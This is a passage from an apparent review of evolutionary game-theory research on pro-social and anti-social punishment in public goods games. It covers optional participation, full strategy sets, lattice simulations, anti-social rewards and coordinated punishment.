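In most of the models so far, a single pro-social punisher among defectors earns less than they do, so punishers become common only by chance or if enough of them are present at the start. But if players may stay out of the game, those who do can displace the defectors. Punishers can then spread among these non-participants, where there is nobody to punish.

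### How opting out lets punishers spread

*The Emergence of Altruistic Punishment* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) added a third option to contributing and defecting. A loner stays out of the public goods game and earns a fixed payoff. Someone who gathers mushrooms instead of joining a collective hunt is a loner, even if they live with others. Fowler had proposed the idea in 2005, but in his model a single cooperator could play the game alone and do as well as if the whole population contributed. Hauert and colleagues cancel the game if fewer than two people join, and anyone who wanted to play then earns the same as a loner.

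In their main example, groups of five form at random from a population of 100. A contribution costs C = 1 and produces a benefit of B = 3, which the participants share equally. Each player earns 2 if all five contribute and 0 if all five defect, while a loner earns 1. Without punishment, the three options replace one another in a cycle:

1. Defectors replace cooperators. A defector in a group with four cooperators earns 2.4, and each of the cooperators earns 1.4.
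2. Loners replace defectors, because a loner earns 1 and a defector among defectors earns 0.
3. Cooperators replace loners. The first cooperator finds no partner and earns 1, like everyone else. But when two cooperators meet, each earns 2.

A few defectors cannot prevent the third step, because so few people take part. With two participants, a contributor gets back 1.5 from a contribution of 1, so each earns more by contributing, whatever the other does. This is the condition that favoured contributors in small groups, n < B/C, with n now the number of participants. As cooperators multiply, more people take part, and once games have more than three participants, defecting again earns more than contributing.

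Pro-social punishers enter the cycle at the third step. A punisher loses K = 1 for each player it punishes, and a punished player loses P = 2 for each punisher. A lone punisher among four defectors earns −4.4, but a punisher among loners has nobody to punish and spreads as easily as a non-punishing cooperator. Once punishers have taken over, a defector who meets four of them gets 2.4 from the pool and loses 8 to punishment, while a loner earns 1 and the punishers earn 2. Neither defectors nor loners can then spread, so the cycle stops.

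Punishers can still be replaced after they take over. When there are no defectors, non-punishing cooperators earn as much as punishers, so a single non-punishing cooperator has a 1 in 100 chance of eventually replacing all the punishers. Defectors can then return. Hauert and colleagues therefore calculated how much of the time the population spends in each state, assuming that mutations are so rare that each new mutant either takes over or dies out before the next appears.

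| Game | Pro-social punishers | Non-punishing cooperators | Defectors | Loners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory, with punishment | 0.2% | 0.2% | 99.6% | – |
| Optional, without punishment | – | 41% | 15% | 44% |
| Optional, with punishment | 67% | 18% | 6% | 9% |

In populations of 1,000, punishers prevailed more than 80% of the time.

This result depends on chance. In an infinitely large population, some starting points of the same model lead to a mixture of punishers and non-punishing cooperators, while others lead to endless cycles of cooperators, defectors and loners without any punishers. Punishers must still cross a threshold when players can opt out, but opting out gives a finite population repeated opportunities to cross it by luck. The population then tends to stay on the cooperative side for a long time.

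Two variations made little difference. In one, punishers could also fine cooperators who did not punish. They seldom had occasion to, because defectors, punishers and non-punishing cooperators are almost never present together when mutations are rare. In the other, punishers could also fine loners. This mattered mainly when fining loners was costly. Non-punishing cooperators then had to displace the loners before punishers could take over. In both, only contributors could punish.

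### The full set of 24 strategies

Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The evolution of anti-social punishment in optional public goods games*, removed that restriction. In their model, a player contributes, defects or opts out, and either punishes or spares each of the three types: cooperators, defectors and loners. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 strategies. They compared this full set with the one Hauert and colleagues had used, in which the only punishers are cooperators who punish defectors.

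Populations again had 100 members, who met in groups of five, and mutations were rare. To check that the result did not depend on particular values, Rand and Nowak repeated the calculation for 100,000 randomly chosen sets of parameters. They fixed C at 1 and varied B between 1 and 5, the loner's payoff between 0 and what a member of a fully cooperative group earns, K between 0 and 5, and P between one and five times K. The averages were as follows.

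| | No punishment | Restricted set | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 34% | 87% | 34% |
| Defectors | 18% | 6% | 30% |
| Loners | 48% | 8% | 37% |

Punishment more than doubled cooperation when only cooperators could punish, but did not increase it when everyone could. With all strategies available, cooperators prevailed less than half the time for more than 98% of the parameter sets. Their average share was close to one third, as one would expect if contributing, defecting and opting out were equally successful.

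Three strategies were most common, each at 20% to 22%: cooperators who punish only defectors, defectors who punish only loners, and loners who punish only cooperators. Each punishes the type that would otherwise replace it. The table below shows how a single newcomer fares with the values in Rand and Nowak's worked example, where B = 3, C = 1, K = 0.3, P = 1 and a loner earns 1.

| Existing population | Its members earn about | Newcomer | Newcomer's payoff if nobody punishes | Newcomer's payoff if everyone punishes newcomers of this type |
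|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 2 | Defector | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| Defectors | 0 | Loner | 1 | −3 |
| Loners | 1 | Cooperator | 1 | −3 |

Each existing member loses very little by driving out a newcomer. In a population of 100, a loner meets a lone cooperator in about 4% of groups, so punishing lowers that loner's payoff by about 0.012 on average, but the cooperator meets four punishers every time.

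Without punishment, cooperators do better than loners as soon as there are two of them. If loners punish cooperators, cooperators in a large population do better only when they make up about 58% of it. Cooperators who punish the loners in return still need to make up about 42%. Loners who punish cooperators thus add a high threshold to what was the easiest step of the cycle, much as anti-social punishers do in a compulsory game.

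These loners did most of the punishing of cooperators. Loners who punished cooperators made up 31% of the population on average, compared with 8% for defectors who did so.

No type keeps its protection forever, because non-punishers of the same type can replace its punishers by chance. The next type can then enter, and the old cycle resumes. Rand and Nowak conclude that punishment mostly protects whichever type is already common. They compare the result to a tragedy of the commons, because everyone would be better off if nobody punished, but any type that stopped punishing would lose its protection.

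High levels of cooperation required a large benefit from contributions and very weak punishment. In parameter sets where cooperators prevailed more than 65% of the time, the punishment strength P averaged 0.11, compared with 7.45 overall. Stronger punishment protects defectors and loners as well as cooperators, so chance determines which of them prevails.

### The compulsory game

Rand and Nowak also removed the option to stay out of the game, which leaves eight strategies. Averaged over 10,000 parameter sets, non-punishing defectors and anti-social punishers each made up 50% of the population, and every other strategy made up less than 0.1%. The two are equally common because there are no cooperators for the anti-social punishers to punish.

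Anti-social punishers are only part of the reason defectors prevail. In the compulsory game of Hauert and colleagues, defectors prevailed 99.6% of the time even though nobody could punish cooperators. When mutation is rare and selection is strong, a lone pro-social punisher cannot spread among defectors, whether or not they punish cooperators, so the choice of strategy set hardly matters.

It does matter when selection is weak, meaning that payoffs only slightly influence who copies whom. With the restricted set, pro-social punishers then became the most common type even in the compulsory game. With the full set, they became the second most common type at intermediate strengths of selection, but anti-social punishers were more common than them at every strength Rand and Nowak tried.

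### Do people who opt out punish cooperators?

In most experiments on punishment, nobody can opt out. Rand and Nowak suggested that many low contributors in these experiments would rather not play, and bring habits to the laboratory that suit a loner. If so, people who opt out when they can should contribute less than others when they have to play, and punish high contributors more.

Rand and Nowak tested both in one-shot games with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks. Each member of a four-person group received 40 cents, and the experimenters doubled all contributions. Anyone who opted out received 50 cents, which was more than a player would earn if nobody contributed but less than if everyone did.

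The first experiment had 124 participants. Of these, 73 played an optional game and then a compulsory one with new partners, without learning the result of the first. About a third opted out of the optional game. Those who opted out contributed 20.4 cents on average in the compulsory game, compared with 29.4 cents for those who had chosen to play. The other 51 played only the compulsory game and contributed about as much as the first group did overall, so playing the optional game first did not seem to affect behaviour.

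In the second experiment, 196 people played an optional game and then a compulsory game with punishment. They could pay 4 cents to deduct 12 from another player, or 8 cents to deduct 24, and stated in advance how much they would punish someone at each level of contribution. The quarter who had opted out spent about twice as much as the others on punishing people who contributed at least as much as they did. They also punished full contributors more, even after Rand and Nowak controlled for the lower contributions of those who had opted out.

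Both results fit the predictions, but the support for the model is indirect. People who opted out still contributed half their money when they had to play, so they were not simply defectors. They punished low contributors about as much as other participants did, whereas the most common loner in the model punishes only cooperators. They also had no chance to stay out and punish those who had joined, as loners do in the model. Rand and Nowak note that habits from optional games are not the only possible explanation.

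In *Voluntary play increases cooperation in the presence of punishment*, Pancotto, Righi and Takács (2023) ran similar games with 236 residents of several Italian towns, but people who opted out of the game with punishment could still punish and be punished. Loners again contributed less than others in the compulsory games, but they did not punish high contributors more. In the optional game, they rarely punished high contributors. Most punishment of high contributors came from people who took part and contributed little.

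The Italian result is better evidence about the strategy in the model, but only 38 people opted out of the game with punishment, too few to rule out a moderate tendency to punish cooperators in the compulsory game. Opting out also paid less than in the American researchers' experiments. It paid 40 tokens, the same as the starting amount, so in a game without punishment a person could do at least as well by joining and keeping everything. People who opt out on those terms may only want to avoid the interaction, as Pancotto and colleagues suggest, while a higher payoff for opting out may also attract people with other motives.

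### Leaving loners alone

García and Traulsen (2012), in *Leaving the loners alone*, questioned the role of loners in Rand and Nowak's model. If loners can neither punish nor be punished, cooperators who punish defectors prevail again, even though defectors can still punish cooperators.

Defectors who punish cooperators can keep cooperators out, but they earn 0 among themselves, while a loner earns 1. Loners replace them because these defectors can no longer punish loners. Cooperators then replace the loners, who can no longer punish cooperators. Pro-social punishers are the only type that can still punish the next type in the cycle, defectors, and so avoid being replaced.

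Both halves of the exemption matter. If loners could still punish, those who punish cooperators would again be hard to replace. If defectors could still punish loners, a population of defectors could again prevent anyone from opting out. Loners do not need protection from contributors, however, because contributors who punish loners leave the rest of the cycle intact. This fits the finding of Hauert and colleagues that fining loners had little effect.

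In the Italian experiment, high contributors punished people who opted out about as heavily as they punished low contributors, so it would be unrealistic to assume that nobody punishes loners. But people who contributed nothing spent the least on punishment overall. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that loners punish cooperators or that defectors punish loners, the two strategies that block cooperation in Rand and Nowak's model.

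### When mutation is frequent

The results of these calculations depend on how often players try new strategies. A loner who punishes cooperators does worse than a loner who leaves the punishing to others, so second-order free riding weakens this kind of punishment too. But very rare mutation favours punishment because at most two strategies are present at once, so the two kinds of loner almost never face cooperators at the same time.

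When Rand and Nowak raised the mutation rate in their simulations so that players switched to a random strategy 1% of the time, the share of players who punished cooperators fell from 40% to 25%, and the share of loners who never punish rose from 4% to 14%, but cooperation stayed at 34%. Their conclusion about cooperation is therefore more robust than their claim that selection strongly favours loners who punish.

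Hauser, Nowak and Rand (2014), in *Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics*, studied still higher mutation rates. Under exploration dynamics, people often try out strategies regardless of their payoffs. An earlier model by Traulsen and others, which used the restricted set, had suggested that this helps cooperation because it constantly supplies new punishers of defectors.

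The effect of the strategy set can be seen when mutation dominates, so that all strategies are about equally common. An example is a compulsory game in groups of five from a large population, with B = 3, C = 1, K = 0.3 and P = 1. A contributor gets back 0.6 of each contribution, for a net loss of 0.4.

With the restricted set, a third of the players are pro-social punishers, a third are non-punishing cooperators and a third are defectors. A defector loses about 1.33 to punishment. Contributors lose 0.4 by contributing and, on average, another 0.2 by punishing, so they end up about 0.73 ahead of defectors.

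When all four strategies are equally common, half of all players punish cooperators and half punish defectors. Cooperators and defectors each lose 2 to punishment and spend the same amount punishing others. Cooperators therefore earn 0.4 less than defectors, as they would if nobody punished. Powers and colleagues began some of their simulations from this balance, with each strategy at 25%. Frequent mutation keeps pushing a population back towards it.

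Hauser and colleagues found the same cancellation in the optional game. In simulations with populations of about 100, selection never favoured cooperation when all punishment strategies were available, whatever the mutation rate. Every kind of punishment was also less common than it would have been under mutation alone.

Exempting loners from punishment no longer helped either, and even did harm, because cooperators and defectors kept punishing each other while loners avoided the losses. If the nine strategies in this version are equally common, a participant in the game above loses about 1.8 to punishment and spends about 0.5 on punishing others, but a loner loses nothing. García and Traulsen's result therefore holds when mutation is rare but fails when it is frequent enough. Hauser and colleagues left open how the mutation rate at which it fails depends on the other parameters.

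How often people try new strategies is also uncertain. Hauser and colleagues cite evidence that people usually avoid strategies that are worse no matter what others do, which suggests that they rarely try new ones. They also cite evidence that much of the play in cooperation experiments is random, which suggests that people try new strategies often.

### Which strategies a model should include

The difference between 87% and 34% cooperation comes entirely from which strategies are permitted, so the result of a model that allows only cooperators to punish is largely built into its assumptions. Rand and Nowak argue that there is no reason to restrict punishment to cooperators in advance, since real people do punish cooperators. In their re-analysis of cross-cultural data, such punishment already occurred in the first round, so retaliation does not explain all of it. *Evolution of coordinated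 punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* also includes anti-social strategies in its model of coordinated punishment.

Including more strategies does not necessarily make the model neutral, because when mutation is frequent, the set of available strategies determines how common each kind of punishment is. The full set contains as many strategies that punish cooperators as strategies that punish defectors, and a mutant is equally likely to adopt any of them, so the two kinds of punishment cancel out. Real people may not experiment so evenly. In Rand and Nowak's second experiment, where 1 stood for mild and 2 for severe punishment, participants assigned an average of 0.62 to people who contributed nothing and 0.36 to full contributors.

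A fairly small imbalance in punishment could be enough to favor contributors. In the compulsory game above, suppose contributors are as likely as defectors to punish each type. Contributors then have the advantage if the share of players who punish defectors exceeds the share who punish cooperators by more than 10 percentage points. Whether mutation supports or undermines cooperation therefore depends on which strategies people actually try, which theorists cannot determine by listing every logical combination.

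Even the set of 24 strategies leaves out many possibilities. Rand and Nowak did not include punishment of those who fail to punish, because with so many strategies it was unclear whom such punishers should target. In Salahshour's model, such punishment sometimes let pro-social punishers win even though defectors could punish too. The 24 strategies also don't let players respond to what they know about others.

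In *Reputation and Punishment sustain cooperation in the Optional Public Goods Game*, Podder, Righi and Pancotto (2021) let players contribute, defect or opt out depending on the average reputation of the others in their group. Together with the choices about punishment, this gives 88 strategies. Each player's reputation is public and based on their latest action. Contributing always earns a good reputation, and the population's social norm determines whether opting out or defecting looks worse. Groups play repeatedly before they dissolve, and players keep their reputations afterwards.

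Without punishment or reputation, about 20% of actions were contributions. Allowing every kind of punishment reduced contributions further and increased opting out, in line with Rand and Nowak's result. Reputation alone raised contributions to about 40% if the norm treated opting out as less bad than defecting. Most of the increase came from players who would otherwise have opted out. With both reputation and punishment, cooperation was high under every norm that did not treat opting out as worse than defecting, and punishment of cooperators almost disappeared.

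The successful strategies took part when the group had a good enough reputation and otherwise stayed out. Loners in this model are often cooperators waiting for a group with a better reputation, and they would gain little from punishing the people they hope to join. Cooperation can therefore survive the full range of punishment, provided that people have good information about one another. The model assumes the best case, in which everyone learns every reputation without error. Podder and colleagues also excluded strategies they found counterintuitive, such as cooperating only in groups of defectors or loners, so they too had to judge which behaviour was plausible.

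Loners who punish contributors are easier to imagine outside a public goods game. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* cites them as the closest precedent for one of its strategies. Its model has defenders of democratic institutions, disruptors who break democratic norms, and a public that tolerates disruptors but penalises defenders for confronting them. People in this public can punish without seeking anybody out, by withdrawing their votes or approval from whichever side they blame for the conflict.

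The evidence for the two parts of this behaviour comes from separate studies. In survey experiments, a candidate who took an undemocratic position lost about 12 percentage points of the vote overall, but only about 3.5 points in the most realistic contests. Other studies found that highly disruptive protest reduces support for a movement. The model assumes that the people who excuse norm-breaking also penalise those who oppose it, but no one has tested this.

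The model also reverses the cycle found in the optional public goods game without punishment, where defectors replace cooperators, loners replace defectors and cooperators replace loners. Here defenders beat disruptors, the public beats defenders, and disruptors beat the public. With other payoffs, the public and the disruptors settle into a stable mixture without defenders, even though defenders would beat disruptors alone. Penalties for defenders can therefore prevent defenders from succeeding without directly helping disruptors. In finite populations, however, disruptors keep returning only if mutation or some other source reintroduces strategies that have died out.

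## Fixed neighbours on a lattice

In the models so far, groups dissolve, migrants arrive, or each game brings together a new random set of players. But many people deal with the same few others for years. Theorists often represent this with a lattice, a grid on which each player occupies one site and interacts only with nearby players. Because players copy their neighbours, each strategy tends to form clusters, even though nobody chooses their neighbours.

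### Clusters and their borders

Perc and colleagues explain that a cooperator in the middle of a cluster meets only other cooperators, so defectors cannot exploit it. Strategies compete only where clusters meet. In a well-mixed population, a strategy needs a large enough share of the whole population to succeed, but on a lattice it can spread from one small patch to the whole lattice if the patch's borders keep moving outwards.

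In the lattice model of Szolnoki and Perc, each player has four neighbours and belongs to five overlapping groups of five, one centred on the player and one on each neighbour. A player's payoff is the total from all five games. Contributing costs C = 1 per game, so the benefit B equals the multiplier on contributions.

Suppose the multiplier is 3, nobody punishes, and a large area of cooperators meets a large area of defectors along a straight border. A cooperator in the front row earns 5.8 and the defector opposite earns 4.2, so copying tends to move the border into the defectors' area. But players sometimes copy a worse strategy by mistake. If one cooperator in the front row switches to defection, it has three cooperating neighbours and earns 7.8, while the cooperators on either side of it in the row earn 4.6. They are then likely to switch too, which widens the gap in the row of cooperators.

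Clustering lowers the multiplier that cooperators need to survive, but only to a limited extent. In *Antisocial pool rewarding does not deter public cooperation* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2015), cooperators without any incentives survive on the lattice if the multiplier exceeds about 3.74. In a well-mixed population with equal starting shares, it would have to exceed 5, the group size. In simulations at a multiplier of 3.8, just above the lattice threshold, a straight border between cooperators and defectors broke up almost immediately, and only small clusters of cooperators lasted.

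### Two-player games and the update rule

In earlier lattice models, punishment and cooperation could evolve together, but usually only defectors could be punished. Nakamaru, Rand and colleagues (2010) dropped that restriction in *Anti-social punishment can prevent the co-evolution of punishment and cooperation*. Selection could then favour anti-social punishment, and punishment no longer promoted cooperation.

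Hauser and colleagues modelled players who met in pairs for a prisoner's dilemma, in which a cooperator pays C to give a partner B. Each player could then pay K to harm the partner by P. They report that, on a lattice with "viability updating", anti-social punishment stopped cooperative mutants from invading a population of defectors.

An update rule specifies how payoffs affect which strategies spread. Nakamaru, in *The coevolution of altruism and punishment*, distinguishes a viability rule, under which payoffs affect only survival, from a fertility rule, under which they affect only reproduction. Under the viability rule, players with low payoffs are more likely to die, and others then take their places. A player can therefore gain by harming its neighbours, even if its own payoff does not rise.

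Armao (2009), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics, Cooperation, and Costly Punishment*, presents an early version of the same joint research, for a well-mixed population in which each player meets z random opponents. If selection is weak, a strategy's success under viability updating is

z × (its average payoff) − (an opponent's average payoff against it).

Punishing all z opponents costs zK and reduces the second term by P. Punishment is therefore advantageous in itself if P exceeds zK, which is 4K with four opponents. Under the replicator rule, however, a strategy's success depends only on its own payoff, so harming an opponent brings no direct gain.

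The table compares the two rules.

| Outcome | Replicator rule | Viability rule |
|---|---|---|
| A rare pro-social punisher can invade non-punishing defectors | never | if P > z(C + K) + B |
| A rare pro-social punisher can invade anti-social punishers | never | never |
| Common pro-social punishers can resist non-punishing defectors | if P > C | if P > C + (B + K)/z |
| Defectors who punish everyone can resist non-punishing defectors | never | if P > zK |

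Suppose C and K are 1, B is 3 and each player has four opponents. A rare pro-social punisher can invade non-punishing defectors under the viability rule if P is above 11. If the defectors punish cooperators, no value of P is high enough. Raising P lowers the defectors' payoffs but lowers the invader's success more, because all four opponents punish it. This calculation leaves out the lattice, but it suggests why anti-social punishment blocked cooperative mutants there too.

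In Armao's analysis, cooperation had poor prospects regardless of the update rule, but the kind of defector that prevailed depended on the rule. Under the replicator rule, the population ended up as a drifting mixture of non-punishing defectors and anti-social punishers. Even when P was above C, second-order free riders eventually replaced pro-social punishers.

Under the viability rule, defectors who punished everybody, including each other, could prevail if punishment was harmful enough. Armao compared this result with an earlier model that left out all punishment of cooperators. In that model, pro-social punishers were the only strategy that no other could invade in three ranges of B and P. With all eight strategies available, defectors who punished everybody were the only such strategy in those ranges.

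### When clusters alone sustain cooperation

Szolnoki and Perc's 2017 model has the same four strategies as the model of Powers and colleagues. Here P is the harm a player suffers in a game if all four others punish, and K is the cost of punishing all four. Each site starts with one of the four strategies, chosen at random with equal probability. Players then copy their neighbours until the average share of each strategy stops changing. The lattices ranged from 400 by 400 to 6,000 by 6,000 sites.

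At a multiplier of 3.8, where some cooperators survive without punishment, anti-social punishment had little effect. With K at 0.4, the final population depended on P.

| Harm of punishment, P | Strategies that remain |
|---|---|
| Below 0.229 | Non-punishing cooperators and non-punishing defectors |
| 0.229 to 0.361 | Pro-social punishers and non-punishing defectors |
| Above 0.361 | Pro-social punishers only |

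Pro-social punishers replaced non-punishing cooperators despite bearing an extra cost. On the lattice, the two kinds of cooperator form separate clusters, and each competes with defectors for space. Once punishment is harmful enough, the punishers' clusters resist defectors better, so they expand into space that the other cooperators lose.

Anti-social punishers survived only when the cost of punishing was very low. At K = 0.02, they replaced non-punishing defectors once P reached 0.284 and coexisted with pro-social punishers over a narrow range. The share of pro-social punishers fell slightly, but they took over completely as P rose further.

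### How non-punishing defectors protect punishing cooperators

At a multiplier of 3.0, clusters alone cannot sustain cooperation. If only the two kinds of punisher are present, the anti-social punishers win whatever the values of P and K. With all four strategies, however, pro-social punishers can take over the entire lattice.

The payoffs at a straight border partly explain this. The table below uses P = 0.8 and K = 0.36, values at which Szolnoki and Perc found that pro-social punishers prevail.

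| Strategies on either side of the border | Contributor's payoff | Defector's payoff | Contributor's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-punishing cooperators and non-punishing defectors | 5.80 | 4.20 | 1.60 |
| Pro-social and anti-social punishers | 3.77 | 2.17 | 1.60 |
| Pro-social punishers and non-punishing defectors | 5.17 | 2.80 | 2.37 |

The two kinds of punisher harm each other equally, so the contributors' lead is the same as if nobody punished. At this multiplier, that lead is too small, because contributors lose more from breaks in the border than they gain along its straight parts. Contributors have a larger lead over defectors who do not punish back.

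Pro-social punishers therefore need non-punishing defectors between them and the anti-social punishers. Such a layer can last because, as the table shows, a non-punishing defector next to pro-social punishers earns 2.80, while an anti-social punisher there earns 2.17. Both suffer the same punishment, but only the anti-social punisher pays to punish the cooperators. Under the model's copying rule, an anti-social punisher that compares itself with such a neighbour has about a 78% chance of becoming a non-punishing defector. Farther from the cluster, where there are no cooperators to punish, the two kinds of defector earn the same.

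Szolnoki and Perc followed the process in a population of 800 by 800:

1. Both kinds of cooperator decline quickly from the random start, because they have not yet formed compact clusters.
2. Most of the lattice becomes a patchwork of non-punishing defectors and anti-social punishers. A small cluster of pro-social punishers survives inside an area of non-punishing defectors.
3. The cluster grows into the surrounding defectors. At the outer edge of this layer, non-punishing defectors replace anti-social punishers, so the layer moves outwards as the cluster grows.
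4. Once the anti-social punishers are gone, the pro-social punishers replace the remaining non-punishing defectors.

By step 6,000, only pro-social punishers were left. (In each step, every player has one chance on average to change strategy.)

Szolnoki and Perc tested the protective layer directly in a second simulation. They placed two clusters of pro-social punishers in an area of anti-social punishers. One cluster was large and unprotected, while the other was small and surrounded by a thin layer of non-punishing defectors. The large cluster shrank, while the small one grew and occupied the whole lattice after 2,000 steps.

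Second-order free riding usually undermines pro-social punishment, but here it removes anti-social punishers. Non-punishing cooperators could weaken pro-social punishers in a similar way, but at this multiplier those cooperators die out early.

### Why cheaper punishment can hurt cooperation

The protective layer depends on punishment being costly. If K falls from 0.36 to 0.065, a non-punishing defector next to the cluster earns only 0.11 more than an anti-social punisher there, down from 0.63. The chance that the anti-social punisher switches when it compares itself with such a neighbour then drops from 78% to about 56%.

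With K at 0.065 and P at 0.52, the simulations ended in a lasting cycle. Anti-social punishers replaced pro-social punishers, pro-social punishers replaced non-punishing defectors, and non-punishing defectors replaced anti-social punishers near cooperators. When the cost of punishing was even lower, anti-social punishers could take over completely.

Szolnoki and Perc measured how fast each strategy advanced into the next one's area. Raising the cost of punishment helped non-punishing defectors against anti-social punishers, but pro-social punishers gained most, because they then had more non-punishing defectors to replace. But if punishing costs too much relative to the harm it does, pro-social punishers can no longer displace even non-punishing defectors, and all cooperators die out.

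Lowering the cost of punishment also slightly raises the threshold for pro-social punishers against anti-social punishers in a well-mixed population, but on the lattice it can change which strategy wins.

### Why small lattices mislead

At a multiplier of 3.0, the outcome depends on whether a cluster of pro-social punishers survives the early decline and is surrounded by non-punishing defectors, which is rare. On the 800 by 800 lattice, with 640,000 players, pro-social punishers only just survived.

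If one such cluster survives per 640,000 players, fewer than 2% of runs on a 100 by 100 lattice would contain one, while a 6,000 by 6,000 lattice would contain more than 50. This rate is only a rough guide because it comes from a single run, but it shows how a researcher who ran many simulations on small lattices could conclude that defection always wins, even though a surviving cluster would have taken over.

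Chance can also end the three-strategy cycle, because one of the strategies sometimes becomes extremely rare. If it dies out, one of the remaining two replaces the other. Szolnoki and Perc therefore used lattices of 5,400 by 5,400 to study the cycle. Near the boundaries between outcomes, even 6,000 by 6,000 could be too small, so they started some simulations with large patches of each strategy already in place. A lattice of 100 by 100 was then enough to demonstrate the cycle.

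These methods identify the state that wins in a very large population once every possible cluster has had a chance to form. That state may not be the best prediction for a community of a few hundred people, which might never produce the necessary cluster. Simulations on a small lattice may give the right result for such a community, even though they give the wrong one for the large-population limit.

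The simulations also leave out mutation. At a multiplier of 3.0, a lattice full of pro-social punishers stays that way because nothing reintroduces other strategies. With mutation, non-punishing cooperators could replace the punishers by chance and let defectors back in, as in a well-mixed population. Mutation might also help cooperation by creating new clusters of pro-social punishers. The net effect is hard to predict without simulations that include mutation.

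Salahshour included mutation when running the model with punishment funds on a 200 by 200 lattice, where each player has eight fixed neighbours. Compared with a well-mixed population, pro-social punishers prevailed over anti-social ones at much lower multipliers, but for most multipliers, punishment of either kind had to be more effective to evolve at all.

Cooperation also spread at lower multipliers when punishment was possible, even where no punishers survived. Salahshour attributes this to pro-social punishers, who removed defectors early and so helped non-punishing cooperators form small clusters.

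### Why the two lattice studies disagree

Szolnoki and Perc argue that the 2010 result, which was very sensitive to the starting shares of the strategies, arose because the population was too small. When they repeated their own simulation with the viability rule, the borders became more ragged and the process took longer, but pro-social punishers still won. The update rule alone therefore does not explain the disagreement.

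The starting population probably matters as much as the size of the lattice. Hauser and colleagues describe the 2010 result as a failure of cooperative mutants to invade defectors. Szolnoki and Perc instead start with pro-social punishers on a quarter of the sites, so some start next to each other by chance. In their model, with a multiplier of 3.0, P = 0.8 and K = 0.36, a single pro-social punisher surrounded by non-punishing defectors earns −3.8, while each of its neighbours earns 0.8, so the punisher would almost certainly disappear before a cluster could form. The two results are compatible if pro-social punishers can spread from a protected cluster but not from a single mutant.

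The games and strategies also differ. Szolnoki and Perc kept their own group game with four strategies when they tested the viability rule. It did not include defectors who punish everyone, the type that prevailed under that rule in Armao's analysis. Such defectors would also harm the non-punishing defectors that protect the cluster, so the protection might fail. The 2017 study shows that fixed neighbours can overcome anti-social punishment, but not that they do so for every set of strategies.

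### A similar dispute about rewards

Defectors can also support each other through rewards. In Szolnoki and Perc's 2015 model, cooperators could pay into a fund that rewarded only cooperators who had paid in, and defectors could do the same for defectors. Both funds multiplied payments by the same amount. In a well-mixed population where paying cooperators and paying defectors started out equally common, the defectors won if the contribution multiplier was below 5, however large the rewards were. On the lattice, larger rewards helped cooperators, and at a contribution multiplier of 3.5, raising the rewards alone could change the outcome from all defectors to all cooperators.

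Rewards require several players of the same type in one group, so they encourage both types to cluster and make the borders between them more stable. Clustered cooperators also benefit from each other's contributions, while clustered defectors have only their rewards. Szolnoki and Perc concluded that anti-social rewards do not deter cooperation in structured populations.

dos Santos and Peña (2017), in *Antisocial rewarding in structured populations*, questioned how general this conclusion was. Instead of simulating one lattice, they derived conditions for many kinds of population structure. Each player cooperates with some probability, mutations change that probability slightly, and selection is weak. The effect of population structure is captured by "scaled relatedness", which measures how similar neighbours are after allowing for the fact that they also compete with each other.

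They found that larger rewards help maintain cooperation once it is common but make it harder for cooperation to invade. When nearly everyone defects, defectors easily find others to share rewards with, while a rare cooperator usually finds nobody. With groups of five and a contribution multiplier of 3.5, cooperation can invade only if scaled relatedness exceeds (5R − 3.5)/14, where R is the multiplier on the reward fund. For a large population in which everyone has four neighbours, scaled relatedness is about 0.25 under one common update rule, so cooperation can invade only if R is below 1.4.

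As with punishment, the outcome depends partly on how cooperation starts. A cluster of cooperators that already share rewards can form when players are initially placed at random on a large lattice, but not through small changes to a population of defectors. dos Santos and Peña conclude that spatial structure must be combined with other mechanisms to prevent anti-social rewards from deterring cooperation.

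Szolnoki and Perc's result for punishment also assumes separate strategies and fairly strong selection. *Strict or Graduated Punishment* points out that in such models a single mutation can turn a non-punisher into a full punisher, whereas in its own model offspring usually punish only slightly more or less than their parents. If punishment changes in small steps, the result may depend on the size of the steps and on whether the population initially tends to punish defectors or cooperators.

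## Coordinated punishment and visible institutions

A lone pro-social punisher among defectors usually loses, because it gives up some of its payoff to punish them all and gains little in return. The loss would be smaller if punishers could first find out how many others would join in, and act only when there were enough. Punishers could also fund a visible institution, so that players know before they contribute whether defectors will be punished. But anti-social punishers could do the same, so coordination helps cooperation only if it favours pro-social punishers over anti-social ones.

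### Punishing only when enough others will

*Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) models punishers who signal before they act. Groups have 18 members and last 25 periods on average. In the first period, each punisher sends a costly signal that it is willing to punish. If enough others have signalled too, the punishers contribute and then punish everyone who did not contribute. Otherwise they defect and punish nobody, so they lose only the cost of the signal. Players who never punish start by defecting, but contribute in later periods as long as their group punishes defectors. Players who mean to contribute fail to do so 10% of the time.

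The total cost of punishing a defector also falls as more players take part, because a badly outnumbered target is unlikely to harm them in return. If m players punish together, each loses K/m², so the total cost is K/m. In the main example, the cost of the signal, K and P each equal 1.5C. The table gives approximate results for B = 4C in groups with exactly the required number of punishers. Amounts are in units of C, and a group without punishment would earn zero.

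| Punishers in the group | Cost to each of punishing one defector | Net gain for each while the group lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | −24 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 38 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 54 |

A punisher who signals in vain loses only 1.5, so one success makes up for many failures. This makes the threshold share much lower. A rough calculation with these values suggests that punishers who require three others can spread through randomly formed groups once they make up about 4% of the population. If they require only one other, about 0.2% is enough.

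Still, punishers must pass a threshold frequency to spread, because very rare punishers almost never meet. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles removed this threshold by assuming that group members are slightly related. With a relatedness of 7%, their rough estimate for human foraging groups, punishers who require one, two or three others can spread when rare if B is 4C. If each companion of a rare punisher has a 7% chance of being a punisher too, at least three of the 17 companions are punishers in about 11% of groups. That is frequent enough for punishers to spread when the payoff is 54 for success and −1.5 for failure. If B is only 2C, punishers cannot spread when rare, however many others they require.

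These results depend on the total cost of punishing a defector falling as more punishers join in. If that cost stayed the same, punishers would have to be much more common before selection favoured them.

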